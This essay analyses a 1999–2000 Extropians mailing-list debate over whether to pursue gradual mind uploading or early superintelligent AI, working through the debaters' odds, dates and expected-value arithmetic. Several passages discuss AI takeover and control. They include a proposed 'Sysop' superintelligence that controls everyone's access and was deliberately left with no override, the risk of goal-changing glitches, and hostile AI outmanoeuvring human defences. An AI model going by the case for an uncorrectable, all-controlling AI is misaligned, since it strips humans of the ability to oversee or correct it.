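# When to upload your mind: gradual enhancement or a bet on strong AI

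## The choice between enhancement and strong AI

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer that reproduces how the brain works. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, see it as a way to escape ageing and death and to keep becoming more intelligent. No one can do it yet, so anyone who wants that future has to decide what to support in the meantime. There are two main options. One is brain enhancement, in which drugs, implants and other improvements take over more and more of a person's thinking until all of it runs on a computer. The other is an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, which would keep people alive and upgrade them. The two options compete for effort, and if a hostile AI arrives first, it will end the enhancement project.

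Members of the Extropy Institute's mailing list, Extropians, argued over this choice in 1999 and 2000. Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as a group of futurists, centred in California, who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and abolish governments. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already asked in the magazine *Extropy* what would happen to society if uploading preceded human-level AI. The later argument was more personal, and was mainly between den Otter, who posted under a pseudonym and wanted to upload gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, nineteen years old in the summer of 1999, who wanted AI as soon as anyone could build it.

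### The terms

Gradual uploading replaces or extends parts of the brain one after another while the person stays conscious, or at least goes on functioning. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the most widely discussed method. A tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron and learns to imitate its responses and connections. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot replaces the neuron and passes the processing to a computer by radio. It then moves to another neuron and repeats this until the computer does all the brain's processing.

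In Chalmers's example of scan-and-copy uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, map the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation. The original brain does not survive. In a post, Eugene Leitl (1999) thought that existing microscopes could already image deep-frozen tissue at close to molecular resolution, but that the machinery to do this in bulk was missing, as were the memory and software to handle the images.

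Both forms depend on whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would. In *Paths to Uploading*, Billy Brown (1999) wrote that an upload needs advanced computers, advanced sensors and knowledge of how the brain works. He complained that many scenarios on the list assumed fantastic progress in some of these and hardly any in the rest.

Enhancement covers any means of raising human intelligence, and the list often called it intelligence amplification, or IA. In *Super intelligences*, the list member Entropyfoe (1998) quotes examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking), wearable computers and brain implants. Bostrom listed uploading separately, as a second way to become superintelligent. Den Otter and Brown treated enhancement and uploading as a single progression from implants to uploading.

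"Strong AI" here means AI at or above human level that can improve itself. Yudkowsky's version was the "seed AI", which he expected to enhance itself until it could decide what to do next (*The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). The Singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human. List members called a being far beyond that threshold, whether built or formerly human, a "Power". Brown (January 1999) described how a Power might appear. He expected hardware equal to a human brain to exist several years before software equal to a human mind, so the first program able to keep improving itself would have plenty of computing power. It could then go from slightly above human level to superintelligence in days.

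The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer truly has a mind. A program that redesigned itself and out-invented every laboratory on Earth without experiencing anything would be strong AI in the Extropians' sense but not in Searle's. Den Otter blurred the two senses when he wrote of "conscious AI", since he worried that such a machine would act on its own motives, which an unconscious machine could also do. Consciousness matters more for uploading. Chalmers points out that if only biological systems can be conscious, nobody survives consciously as an upload, and an argument known as Searle's wager builds on that possibility. Chalmers himself leans towards functionalism, the view that the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material.

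Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The usual example is the assembler, a molecular factory. Leitl thought a first crude assembler might produce a much better one within hours, and near-perfect computing hardware within months or years. Such machines could build the neuron-sized robots used in gradual uploading. They could also build weapons, and list members worried about "nanowar" and "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the planet. *IA projects* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes a message in which Den Otter hoped nanotechnology would also provide escape craft and space habitats.

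### The two strategies

- The enhancement-first strategy is to back enhancement that leads to gradual uploading, and to hope that it arrives before strong AI.
- The AI-first strategy is to back the early creation of strong AI, and to rely on it to preserve and upgrade people.

Den Otter championed gradual enhancement. In July 1999 Brown advised him to concentrate on neural interfaces and implants, because these would raise intelligence long before a complete upload was possible. Brown expected that by the time complete uploads were possible, a good part of the population would already be running mostly in software, with the brain as one device among several. Den Otter (1999) agreed entirely, explaining that by "uploading technology" he had meant this whole range of devices. He rejected scanning because it uploads "essentially a 'copy'". He also argued that because uploading was presumably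 harder than conscious AI, people should work harder on uploading and discourage the development of conscious AI.

Den Otter also planned to keep anyone from getting ahead. Because the first uploads would be expensive, he urged transhumanists to accumulate wealth and form a group whose members would all transcend at the same time (den Otter, March 1999). In his message of 13 March 2000, he proposed that "dumb" computers run the procedure, after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys. Simultaneous uploading fits badly with the other part of his plan, because implants that arrive one by one will give somebody the head start it is meant to prevent.

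In den Otter's plan, strong AI was only a last resort, for example if grey goo were eating the planet, or if a handful of survivors were left on a space station whose life support was failing beyond repair. Otherwise, he told More in August 1999, people should begin experimenting with strong AI only after they had become more than human themselves.

The most definite version of the AI-first strategy was the Sysop, a single superintelligent AI that would serve people and stop them from harming one another. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed giving it instructions that it would carry out for lack of anything better to do, since he believed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. One instruction would have it offer den Otter the chance to upload and upgrade. Another would have it prevent the uploaded den Otter from harming others. To do so, the Sysop would have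 to remain more intelligent than he was and have either stronger physical defences or control over his access to the outside world. Yudkowsky thought control over access was the most likely method, and doubted that it would feel constricting.

The AI-first strategy usually ends in uploading too. Yudkowsky expected to upload one day, and on 26 March 2000 he suggested that even a purely selfish person might do best to write a Sysop and let it carry out the upgrade, because a human mind altering itself runs a serious risk of insanity. In den Otter's plan, human engineers upload people using ordinary computers before any strong AI exists, and the participants keep whatever power they have. Yudkowsky's plan leaves uploading to the AI once it is superintelligent, and the AI has power over everyone from then on. Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop and pointed out that a simple glitch could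 change its goals. Yudkowsky conceded that there would be no override. He had considered one and decided that the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of not having one.

Each man also saw a use for the technology the other favored. Den Otter said that he would support a temporary Sysop if uploading and escape into space had clearly failed. Yudkowsky offered brain scans, genetic material and advice to anyone starting a serious enhancement project, including den Otter, and said openly that he regarded enhancement as a means to AI. They disagreed about the purpose of enhancement and about whether any human should try to become a Power before a machine did.

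### Self-interest and the people who argued

Den Otter had argued in March 1999 that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict it and everyone is completely at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person should delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he can take part in it. He put survival first partly for the practical reason that a person must be alive to think about what is right. He also would not accept a successor in his place. When Yudkowsky asked whether it mattered which person a superintelligence had started out as, if all of them would end up the same, den Otter answered that it did, because consciousness demands continuity and he wanted to experience the ascent himself.

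In July 1999 Yudkowsky reminded the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity. A few days later he accepted the label "pure Singularitarian", meaning someone who wants the Singularity as soon as possible, almost regardless of the consequences. (He has since reversed himself. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports him telling More and other veterans of the list that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies.) That summer he also called den Otter's selfishness insane. On 18 March 2000 he said that he was not trying to talk den Otter out of his selfishness, and claimed that the correct action is "invariant under selfishness, altruism, and Externalism". Externalism here means serving whatever goals turn out to be objectively right, if there are any. He hoped to get all the major Extropians and their organisations to agree on that action.

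Both men accepted that the motives of a superintelligent AI were roughly a coin flip. Yudkowsky added that humans are a special case of AIs, so an upgraded upload is no easier to trust than a machine. He also did not believe that a group could upgrade in step. Uploading would therefore help only the one person who got ahead, and any given member of a large group should expect that to be someone else. He argued that a selfish person should prefer the Sysop for this reason, and that an altruist should too, since about 150,000 people die every day and delay leaves time for a war. He also argued that if objective goals exist, every sufficiently intelligent mind will find them, regardless of who it used to be.

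The argument holds only for certain odds. Let *p* be the chance that strong AI preserves people, and *q* the chance that a member of den Otter's group survives by uploading. When *q* is smaller than *p*, the egoist and the altruist both choose AI, as Yudkowsky said. When *q* is larger, an egoist in the group should upload, but an altruist may still prefer AI, because a successful AI would save billions of people and the group might save only its own members. Yudkowsky put *q* far below *p*, and den Otter did not. Den Otter was right that they also had a philosophical dispute, but it affects the decision only if his estimate of the odds was better. An egoist with no prospect of joining such a group has much less reason to side with him.

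The other participants do not fall neatly into two camps:

- Brown, who had recommended implants, was cheerful about AI as well. In March 1999 he wrote that humanity would probably cope with either course, and that anything which speeds up progress is good, because people die while they wait for practical immortality.
- Leitl feared a superintelligence that appeared before uploading was available on a broad scale. He doubted that anyone could do more than delay it, and by October 2000 he was fairly relaxed about his own stake, remarking that he could "only die once".
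- More, by then president of the Extropy Institute, favoured enhancement because he wanted to become something better and had no wish for something better to replace him. He rejected den Otter's premise that superintelligences would treat everyone else as competition, and expected them to gain from trade with more and cleverer partners.
- Paul Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, also preferred enhancement, and complained that he and den Otter seemed to be in the minority.

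### What to back, what comes first, and when to go

The correspondence often conflates three questions that need separate answers: which technology a person should back, which is likely to arrive first, and when to undergo the procedure once it exists.

Den Otter conceded in August 1999 that AI would probably arrive first, but he still wanted to back uploading because nothing would be lost if the attempt failed. These positions are consistent, since the choice of what to back depends on how much backing can change as well as on the forecast. Den Otter thought it could change a lot, because AI researchers had disproportionate influence and uploading might come first if a few leading ones switched sides. More was unsure how far anyone could influence the relative pace. Yudkowsky compared holding back AI to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He argued that it would also slow enhancement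 research, including some of his own, and leave more time for a catastrophe that ruined both plans. If he was right, den Otter's attempt could do harm even if it failed, at least where it involved slowing AI down.

A person could support uploading for decades and still decline to go first. Yudkowsky suggested that if the first uploads turned out to be charitable, the second wave would be much safer to join, because the first would more or less be suicide volunteers. Den Otter thought that animal tests would remove much of the medical danger, and he wanted to be among the first because he did not trust whoever uploaded before him. In Brown's version of the gradual route, the date is harder to name, because a person who accepts one implant after another may never have to decide on a particular day.

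## The odds claimed in 1999 and 2000

In a message that den Otter answered on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, and probably less. His most realistic dates were 2020 for a self-improving AI, some time before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology, and 2040 for the first human Power. Later that day he called it a coin flip whether Powers would treat people well. Even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, he thought the AI route was about ten times as likely to end well as all the others combined. AI therefore accounted for about 27 of his 30 percentage points, which implies that he put the chance of getting AI before some disaster at little more than half.

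The same day, Yudkowsky set out the first version of a comparison he used for a year. He argued that if AIs turn out to be hostile, upgraded humans almost certainly will too, and then only the first human to upgrade will survive. He put den Otter's chance of being that human at one in six billion to begin with, and at most one in a hundred. But a friendly AI would upgrade everyone. He concluded that den Otter should want AI as soon as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be friendly, which by his own figures means as long as that chance is above 1%.

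### The dates

On 23 July 1999, Yudkowsky gave four dates in reply to den Otter's proposal to upload a whole project team simultaneously. He labelled them CRNS, for "current rate, no singularity", meaning that they assumed progress would continue at its present pace. He then calculated how long den Otter would have to hold back everything else, and den Otter corrected the calculation the next day.

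| Event | CRNS date | Delay needed, according to Yudkowsky | Delay needed, according to den Otter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 | 45 years without a nanowar | 25 years |
| Strong AI | 2020 | 40 years | 20 years |
| Uploading becomes possible | 2040 | 20 years in which nobody uploads early | None |
| Uploading reaches the average person | 2060 | | |

Yudkowsky counted to 2060 because he assumed that a simultaneous upload had to wait until ordinary people could afford it. Den Otter counted to 2040. He expected the Singularity to follow immediately after the first wave of uploads, so he thought anyone serious about survival had to be in that wave and should try to get rich. He admitted that holding back AI for 20 years would still be very hard, but he thought it was feasible.

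He also noticed that Yudkowsky's own plan had nanotechnology due five years before AI, which left ample time for it to destroy civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem on 1 August, when he wrote that he expected enough trouble getting AI (due in 2020) to arrive before nanotechnology (due in 2015), and that his chances of success were "dropping into the 30s". *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, and in March 2000 he still called a seed AI before 2015 a realistic possibility.

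A target date can reasonably be earlier than a CRNS date, since it allows for a dedicated project. But if such a project could bring AI forward by ten years, it is less obvious that the twenty-year gap between AI and uploading was fixed, as Yudkowsky implied when he insisted that no amount of optimism or plotting would change the order. To reverse it, den Otter would have needed to speed up uploading by about ten years and delay AI by more than ten, which is a lot to ask but not absurd by the standards of Yudkowsky's own plan.

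The gap also depended heavily on the 2040 date, which Yudkowsky took from a paper on brain analysis by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. Den Otter objected that Merkle had extrapolated from conventional technology. If assemblers arrived in 2015, den Otter expected uploading by about 2020, and he would not have to delay AI at all. The 2015 and 2020 dates were both wrong, but the argument depends more on the gaps between the dates than on the dates themselves.

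### 1% against 10%

Two days after giving the dates, Yudkowsky turned to probabilities. Hughes quotes the figures in his reply:

- The chance that den Otter would be among the first six people to upload was one in a billion before considering anything particular about him (six people out of six billion).
- An "extremely optimistic" estimate of the same chance was 1%.
- An "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent was 10%.

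Yudkowsky concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Hughes accepted both figures for uploading but not the conclusion. He wanted to know how likely Yudkowsky considered benevolence to be, and why anyone should expect it.

The comparison set the best case for uploading against the worst case for AI, so it favored den Otter more than it appears to. Yudkowsky's own estimate was 50%. He explained on 1 August that it was 10% on some days and 30% or 70% on others, so he might as well call it 50%. Even on the days when his estimate was 10%, he thought AI was humanity's best chance.

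The two percentages measure different things, though. The 1% is the chance of getting a place in the first group, ignoring the risk of dying during the upload or afterwards. The 10% is the chance that an AI is benevolent once it exists, so it leaves out the risk of a fatal war before then. If Yudkowsky still thought, as he had in March, that AI had little more than an even chance of arriving in time, his 10% falls to 5% or 6%. That is still higher than the 1%, which would also fall if it included the risk of dying.

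As Yudkowsky quotes him, den Otter did not care whether the group had 600 people or 6,000, as long as they all uploaded at the same time. He argued that if half of all serious transhumanists joined, each would have more than a 1% chance, because hardly anyone else in the world was interested. Yudkowsky answered that the 6,000 would be suicide volunteers, because he did not believe a faithful upload was possible without help from a mind beyond the human level.

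In the same message, den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed him 90% of the time and gave him total bliss the other 10%. He said the rational thing was to look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied, "Yes, but you haven't offered me better odds." Den Otter had asked him to accept 1% instead.

If a person has to get into one of the two machines, Yudkowsky was right, since a 90% chance of death is better than a 99% chance. Den Otter's example is persuasive because people can normally stay out of both. Den Otter believed they had that option, at least for some decades, while Yudkowsky believed that anyone who stayed out would die in a nanotechnological war. The example doesn't show which of them was right about that.

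Den Otter did offer better odds further down, where he put the chance of survival at over 10% for everyone and up to 50% for the people directly involved. He reasoned that uploads would either keep the main parts of their personalities or lose them. If they kept them, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would probably not risk a lethal conflict over it. If they lost them, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. Yudkowsky thought the second case much more likely. He added that den Otter was comparing how desirable the two results would be and neglecting how likely each was, given everything that could go wrong before a group uploaded. Den Otter had said that the speed of AI and nanotechnology affected his 50%, but not how much he had subtracted for it.

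Their estimates for AI were meanwhile getting closer. In August den Otter thought that if superintelligences acted on reason, the chance of benevolence should be a lot lower than 50%. By January 2000 he had written that without hard data, one must assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky replied that this was good enough for him, and asked what had changed den Otter's mind.

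### 30% against 0.1%

When the argument resumed in March 2000, Yudkowsky reduced it to a comparison of two probabilities. On the 14th he put the chance of a Sysop working at 30% or more, and the chance of uploading working for any given person without a Sysop, even if the technology existed, at 0.1% or less. He asked readers to imagine two boxes, one offering a 30% chance of survival and the other 0.1%. He said they didn't need to look inside the boxes, and that freedom, control and Big Brother were irrelevant because 0.3 is more than 0.001.

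Another list member, who posted as sayke, answered within hours. He put uploading at about 70% for himself and a Sysop at no more than 0.1%. He cheerfully admitted that he had made these numbers up, and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. He did base the second figure on his doubt that anyone could build a Sysop at all. Still, his reply shows how little the boxes contribute. They give no reason to believe the two numbers, and a reader who already accepts those numbers already agrees with Yudkowsky.

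Den Otter asked the same question the next day. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% followed from his view that only one upload could win, so each member of a group of a thousand would have one chance in a thousand. Den Otter pointed out that a number from thin air could be anything, including less than 0.1%. He added that 0.1% control over the situation was still better than none.

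Yudkowsky then gave up the 30% and defended a range. Anything below 10% or above 70%, he argued, would claim knowledge that nobody had. A range is all that his conclusion needs, because 10% is still a hundred times 0.1%. (His later reversal put him far below his own floor.)

Den Otter accepted the range, somewhat to his own disadvantage. In the last long exchange, on 26 March, Yudkowsky quotes him as calling it a little optimistic but "reasonable enough". He still found the odds terrible. A patient facing an operation with such odds, he argued, would want a team from a cryonics organisation, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, to stand by at the hospital.

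He disputed the other number, arguing that an upload has two chances to survive. The uploads may reach an agreement backed by the threat of mutual destruction, and all survive. If that fails and they fight to the last, each still has the 0.1% chance. Since he expected superintelligent beings to be too sensible to start such a fight, he put an upload's chances at 10% to 70%, the same as for the Sysop.

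Yudkowsky would not really argue with a 10% to 70% chance that an armed peace among independent Powers would hold, though he preferred 20% to 40%, a range centred on the 30% he had proposed for the Sysop. He objected that the group could never get that far, because its members would have to stay exactly in step from a basement laboratory to superintelligence and finish before anyone built a Sysop. The 0.1% therefore depends on a theory about what happens during the upgrade, and a reader who rejects that theory has no reason to accept the figure.

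### What the winner gets

So far both men had treated survival as the whole prize, although someone who beats all rivals to superintelligence gets far more than someone who shares the Solar System with everyone under a Sysop. On 15 March Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he would rather have one six-billionth of the Solar System's mass for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. The expected mass is the same in both cases. Den Otter said he would take the certain share, but only because the odds in the example were unrealistically bad. He thought that his real rivals were a small financial and technological elite, many of whom did not grasp what they were working on, and that a Sysop was not a certainty either.

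Yudkowsky then replaced the certainty with a gamble. In it, choosing AI gives a 10% to 70% chance of having 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, while choosing uploading gives a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of having 10⁵⁶, a billion times as many. Adding the rest of the galaxy raises the particle counts to 10⁵⁸ and 10⁶⁷ and leaves the ratio unchanged. He offered this as a point in favour of AI but did not multiply the probabilities by the particle counts.

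If value is proportional to the number of particles, the expected values contradict his conclusion. At its highest odds, 70%, AI is worth 0.7 × 10⁴⁷ particles on average, or 7 × 10⁴⁶. At its lowest odds, uploading is worth 10⁻⁹ × 10⁵⁶, or 10⁴⁷, about 1.4 times as much. At 0.1%, uploading is worth 10⁵³ particles, more than a million times as much as AI at 70%.

The result changes if extra matter brings less and less benefit. One simple way to represent this is to count death as zero and let value grow with the logarithm of the number of particles, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The table gives the average value of each gamble under this and three other assumptions.

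| How value grows with particles | AI, at 10% to 70% | Uploading, at 0.0000001% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10⁴⁶ to 7 × 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴⁷ to 10⁵³ |
| With the square root | 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ |
| With the logarithm (base 10) | 4.7 to 32.9 | 0.00000006 to 0.056 |
| Not at all, only survival counts | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.000000001 to 0.001 |

If value is logarithmic, AI is the better bet, because its lowest figure is more than eighty times the highest figure for uploading. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the premise, which he had stated on 13 March, that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass.

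That premise is necessary, but not sufficient as he worded it. If value grows with the square root of mass, a thousand times the mass brings only about 32 times the fun, which fits the premise. But a billion times the mass brings about 32,000 times the fun, and at 0.1% odds uploading wins by a wide margin. For AI to win at every point in his ranges, having a billion times as much matter must be less than a hundred times as valuable. Most people probably do feel that way about owning the Solar System. How they would feel after an upgrade is harder to say, and den Otter remarked that one would have to be a superintelligence to know. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter had to decide based on what he wanted now.

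Neither of them cared much about the particles. Den Otter said he was interested in controlling threats rather than in greed, and Yudkowsky agreed that the differences in wealth were small enough to ignore. For people who mainly want to stay alive, the last row of the table is the relevant one, and the choice again depends entirely on the probabilities.

### Chances and effort

Comparing the probabilities, even correct ones, does not tell a person what to support. Someone who gives money or working years to uploading still benefits if other people build a friendly AI and still dies if they build a hostile one, whereas someone who opens one of Yudkowsky's boxes gets what is in that box. To decide what to support, a person needs to know how much their own effort would change the chance of survival.

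Suppose AI has a 30% chance of saving a certain donor and uploading has a 0.1% chance. So many people already work on AI that a donation would raise its chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Hardly anyone works on uploading, so the same money would raise its chance by a hundredth of a point, to 0.11%. These increments are invented, but they show that the donor can gain ten times as much from supporting uploading even though AI is hundreds of times more likely to save them. For a gifted programmer, the two increments might be reversed, and the programmer should then choose AI.

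Yudkowsky came close to this point several times. On 14 March he defined maintaining control as using the tool with the highest probability of working, which is the rule behind the boxes. On 26 March he wrote that he cared only about the "best available chance which is affected by my actions". That is an improvement, but he considered only whether his actions affect the chance, and the choice depends on how much they affect it.

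In July Yudkowsky had accused den Otter of favouring the 1% because it seemed to be something he could increase, whereas the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", a word Yudkowsky also applied to upgraded humans. Den Otter might have replied that this was a good reason to favour the 1%. If nobody can influence whether an AI is friendly, work on AI can improve the chance of survival only by making the AI arrive before a catastrophe. If the AI has a 50% chance of being friendly, raising the chance that it arrives in time by ten percentage points raises the chance of survival by five points. At Yudkowsky's pessimistic estimate of 10%, the gain is one point. He also argued that den Otter could never raise the 1% to 10%, but it does not have to reach 10% to be the better use of someone's effort.

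Den Otter made a version of the argument, though he addressed it to AI researchers. He complained that Yudkowsky demanded better odds while helping to create the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that no number of researchers changing sides would make uploading the most likely path. He said a breakthrough in enhancement would shift the odds in his favour because "I'll have friends", meaning that he expected enhanced people to work on AI. If he is right, part of any contribution to den Otter's programme would advance Yudkowsky's.

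Yudkowsky also had an argument that did not depend on exact numbers. He would count either AI or uploading as a success, while den Otter wanted him to count only uploading. Den Otter's success would therefore also be Yudkowsky's, but not the reverse. A person with two acceptable outcomes can never have a lower chance of success than a person with only one of them, if both face the same future. But the choice of what to support changes the future. A hostile AI would kill the people still waiting to upload, so trying for AI can remove their chance to do so.

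Den Otter thought that at least nothing would be lost if an attempt at uploading failed. "Nothing but time", Yudkowsky answered, and he did not think there was any to spare. Den Otter valued time in itself, and said that if death was the most likely outcome, ten more years beforehand were better than nothing. Yudkowsky calculated that another decade for six billion people would add only about 1% to all the years humans had ever lived, but conceded that den Otter was calculating for one person. A decade could be a large part of that person's whole life, and the claimed odds of 1% against 10% and 30% against 0.1% don't account for that.

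### Den Otter's concession

On 13 March 2000 den Otter was still comparing AI to Russian roulette, and would hear of it only in an utterly desperate situation. By the 26th he had stated his terms more precisely. As Yudkowsky quotes him, the AI-first strategy makes sense if three things are true:

- Nanotechnology is relatively easy.
- It quickly becomes dangerous and uncontrollable.
- Strong AI is much easier than upgrading humans.

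Even then he called it the "last desperate effort of a dying race". If the situation proved less urgent, gradual uploading was definitely the better choice for a selfish person, who could improve his odds by working harder instead of waiting for the AI to decide. Such a person could also outwit other uploads or make deals with them, which a mere human couldn't do with a superintelligent AI.

None of the three conditions concerns the AI's motives. Den Otter accepted the odds of 10% to 70% and was prepared to take them if the alternative was bad enough. This was a considerable retreat from his position that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat. Yudkowsky replied that he believed all three conditions held. He conceded that his own scenario was open to reasonable doubt, but thought it certain beyond reasonable doubt that nobody would achieve perfect uploading at the first attempt.

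Den Otter's terms leave out an important case, in which nanotechnology is slow or harmless but strong AI is still much easier than upgrading humans. With no nanowar to escape, a selfish person should, by his account, upload gradually. But other people would probably build the AI long before that person had finished, whether they supported it or not. His advice for the less urgent situation therefore works only if uploading can be ready in time, or if somebody can hold AI back until it is.

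## How soon nanotechnology comes and how dangerous it is

Two of den Otter's three conditions for accepting the AI-first strategy are that nanotechnology is relatively easy and that it quickly becomes dangerous. His own plan also needed nanotechnology. Machines small enough to work inside the skull could map neurons or replace them one at a time, and he counted on them to bring uploading forward from 2040 to about 2020. But anyone who can build such machines can also build weapons that end civilisation before anyone has uploaded. Early nanotechnology therefore helps his plan only if people survive from the first weapons until the first upload.

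### The schedule after the first assembler

Yudkowsky had written that almost everything described by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed assemblers in the 1980s, would exist within a year of the first assembler. On 5 August 1999 den Otter asked how that could fit with a gap of 25 years between assemblers and uploading, or 45 years before ordinary people could afford uploading. He argued that such a gap would require progress to slow down, and that without it, speed was no longer a reason to prefer AI.

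In his reply, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded that the Merkle paper behind his 2040 date proposed only a wiring diagram of the brain. He doubted that such a diagram would preserve even basic computational ability. He still remembered seeing 2040 somewhere as an estimate for uploading without nanotechnology. For uploading with nanotechnology, he offered a new schedule counted from the first assembler. The last column below applies this schedule to his forecast of 2015.

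| What becomes possible | Time after the first assembler | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators built as weapons | 3 months | 2015 |
| Spaceships | 6 months | 2015 |
| Shields against runaway replicators | 1 year | 2016 |
| A working lunar colony | 2 years | 2017 |
| Uploading | 4 years | 2019 |
| Uploading kiosks in supermarkets | About 6 years | 2021 |
| Shields against military replicators | Never | |

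This puts uploading a year before his own date for strong AI, although he had insisted that nothing could make uploading come first. After that, his case against waiting for uploading depended on the gap of three years and nine months between the first weapons and the first upload.

The danger of that gap depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the rate is constant at *h*, the chance of surviving four years is e^(−4h). That chance is 50% when *h* is about 0.17, or roughly a 16% risk each year. Counting from three months, when the weapons appear, raises it only to 52%.

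People waiting for AI face the same danger, and by Yudkowsky's dates they face it for five years instead of four. The gap counts in favour of AI only if AI arrives before the assembler or soon after it. Yudkowsky hoped it would arrive before, with a target of 2010. In a message of 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) also described the case where it arrives soon after. He asked people trying to prevent a nanowar to hold it off for at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, and to get the machines to him and a few other AI researchers. He wanted at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought brute force would probably need 10²¹.

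| Hazard rate per year | Survive 2 years (AI built on nanocomputers) | Survive 4 years (uploading) | Survive 5 years (AI in 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| 0.17 | 71% | 51% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| 1 | 14% | 2% | 0.7% |

If AI takes two years and has an even chance of being friendly, uploading after four years is the better bet only if its chance of success is above 0.5 × e^(2h), where *h* is the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 0.05, uploading needs a 55% chance of success, and at 0.17 it needs about 70%. Above about 0.35, waiting to upload is the worse bet even if the upload is certain to work. If AI arrives in 2020, uploading is the better bet at every hazard rate, provided it is at least as likely to work as the AI is to be friendly. Both men spent a great deal of effort on the odds that an AI or an upload would turn out well, but neither estimated *h*.

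### Why Yudkowsky expected a war

Yudkowsky said he thought nanotechnology would blow up the world, so his *h* must have been high. He expected people to make weapons deliberately and then use them, and his reading about the two world wars had made him more sure of this. He wasn't thinking of accidents. In November 1999 he wrote that any half-sane designer could build systems that were not vulnerable to grey goo.

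Yudkowsky had given his reasons in January, when he argued that nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, could be developed with less visible warning, and would give a bigger advantage to whoever struck first. Mutual deterrence would therefore fail, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might launch its missiles before its rival was ready. He argued that shields would not help much, because attack was already easier than defence and nanotechnology would make the imbalance worse. His example was a massed nuclear attack, which nobody can stop. In 2002 he added that a shield would have to stop both the replicators and any fusion bombs they built.

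Yudkowsky also had a scenario for how it would start, in which Zyvex, a company working towards an assembler, succeeds and the US government confiscates the technology. The government then conquers the world or tries to keep the technology secret, and if the secret gets out, somebody launches a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He wasn't sure exactly what would happen, but he expected it to end in either a dictatorship or a nanowar. Someone who mainly wants to survive can live through a dictatorship and upload later, if the dictator allows it, so only the war belongs in *h*.

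Other list members doubted that the weapons would be unstoppable. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Forste (1997) accepted that a replicator would not need an optimised design to copy itself, but expected crude designs to be very easy to counter. Someone who answered Yudkowsky in the 2002 exchange noted that defences also depend on whether anybody develops them. These are fair objections to "never", a very strong word for machines that nobody has designed. They are weaker as objections to the danger of a surprise attack in the first few months, before anyone knows what to defend against.

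Brown thought the danger depended on the order of inventions. If engineers automated design well before the first assembler existed, he expected the assembler's owner to gain overwhelming military dominance within weeks. He doubted that the owner would act decisively enough to use this advantage, so he thought the likely result was a short arms race and then a war that killed nearly everyone. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology appeared together, he thought governments would have time to adjust. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought primitive nanotechnology would lead to wars with poorly developed weapons, whereas instant mastery would let the winner take over with little trouble. He expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

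Events so far fit Brown's bad case better than his good one. AI already designs proteins and does a good deal of engineering work, but nobody has built an assembler. Yudkowsky considers it less dangerous for AI to come first. The two forecasts differ mostly about how governments behave in a crisis, and progress in chemistry won't settle that.

### Running away

In March 1999 den Otter proposed escaping a nanowar by leaving Earth, using a scaled-up version of an existing plan for a Mars mission, with supplies for at least ten years. Uploading research would continue on the way and after landing. By August he had added a bunker in the Australian outback where people could wait until they had built a spaceship. Decoy replicators, molten rock and radiation would keep attackers away. "Nanotech is just stupid goo", he wrote, and people could trick, avoid or destroy it, whereas a hostile superintelligence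 would keep finding new ways through their defences. He thought a nanowar would kill many people, but a malevolent AI would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's own schedule is surprisingly favorable to this plan, because it puts spaceships only three months after the first weapons. The chance of a war in those three months is about 4% at a hazard rate of 0.17, and about 22% at a rate of 1. The people aboard would still need somewhere to live, and by the time of the lunar colony, at two years, those chances rise to about 26% and 83%. But Yudkowsky didn't believe den Otter would get a spaceship at all. He couldn't see where the lunar colonies would come from if the government held the only assemblers. He had already put the probability of the Mars plan at "effectively zero", though he allowed that a self-supporting space colony might just be possible with nanotechnology.

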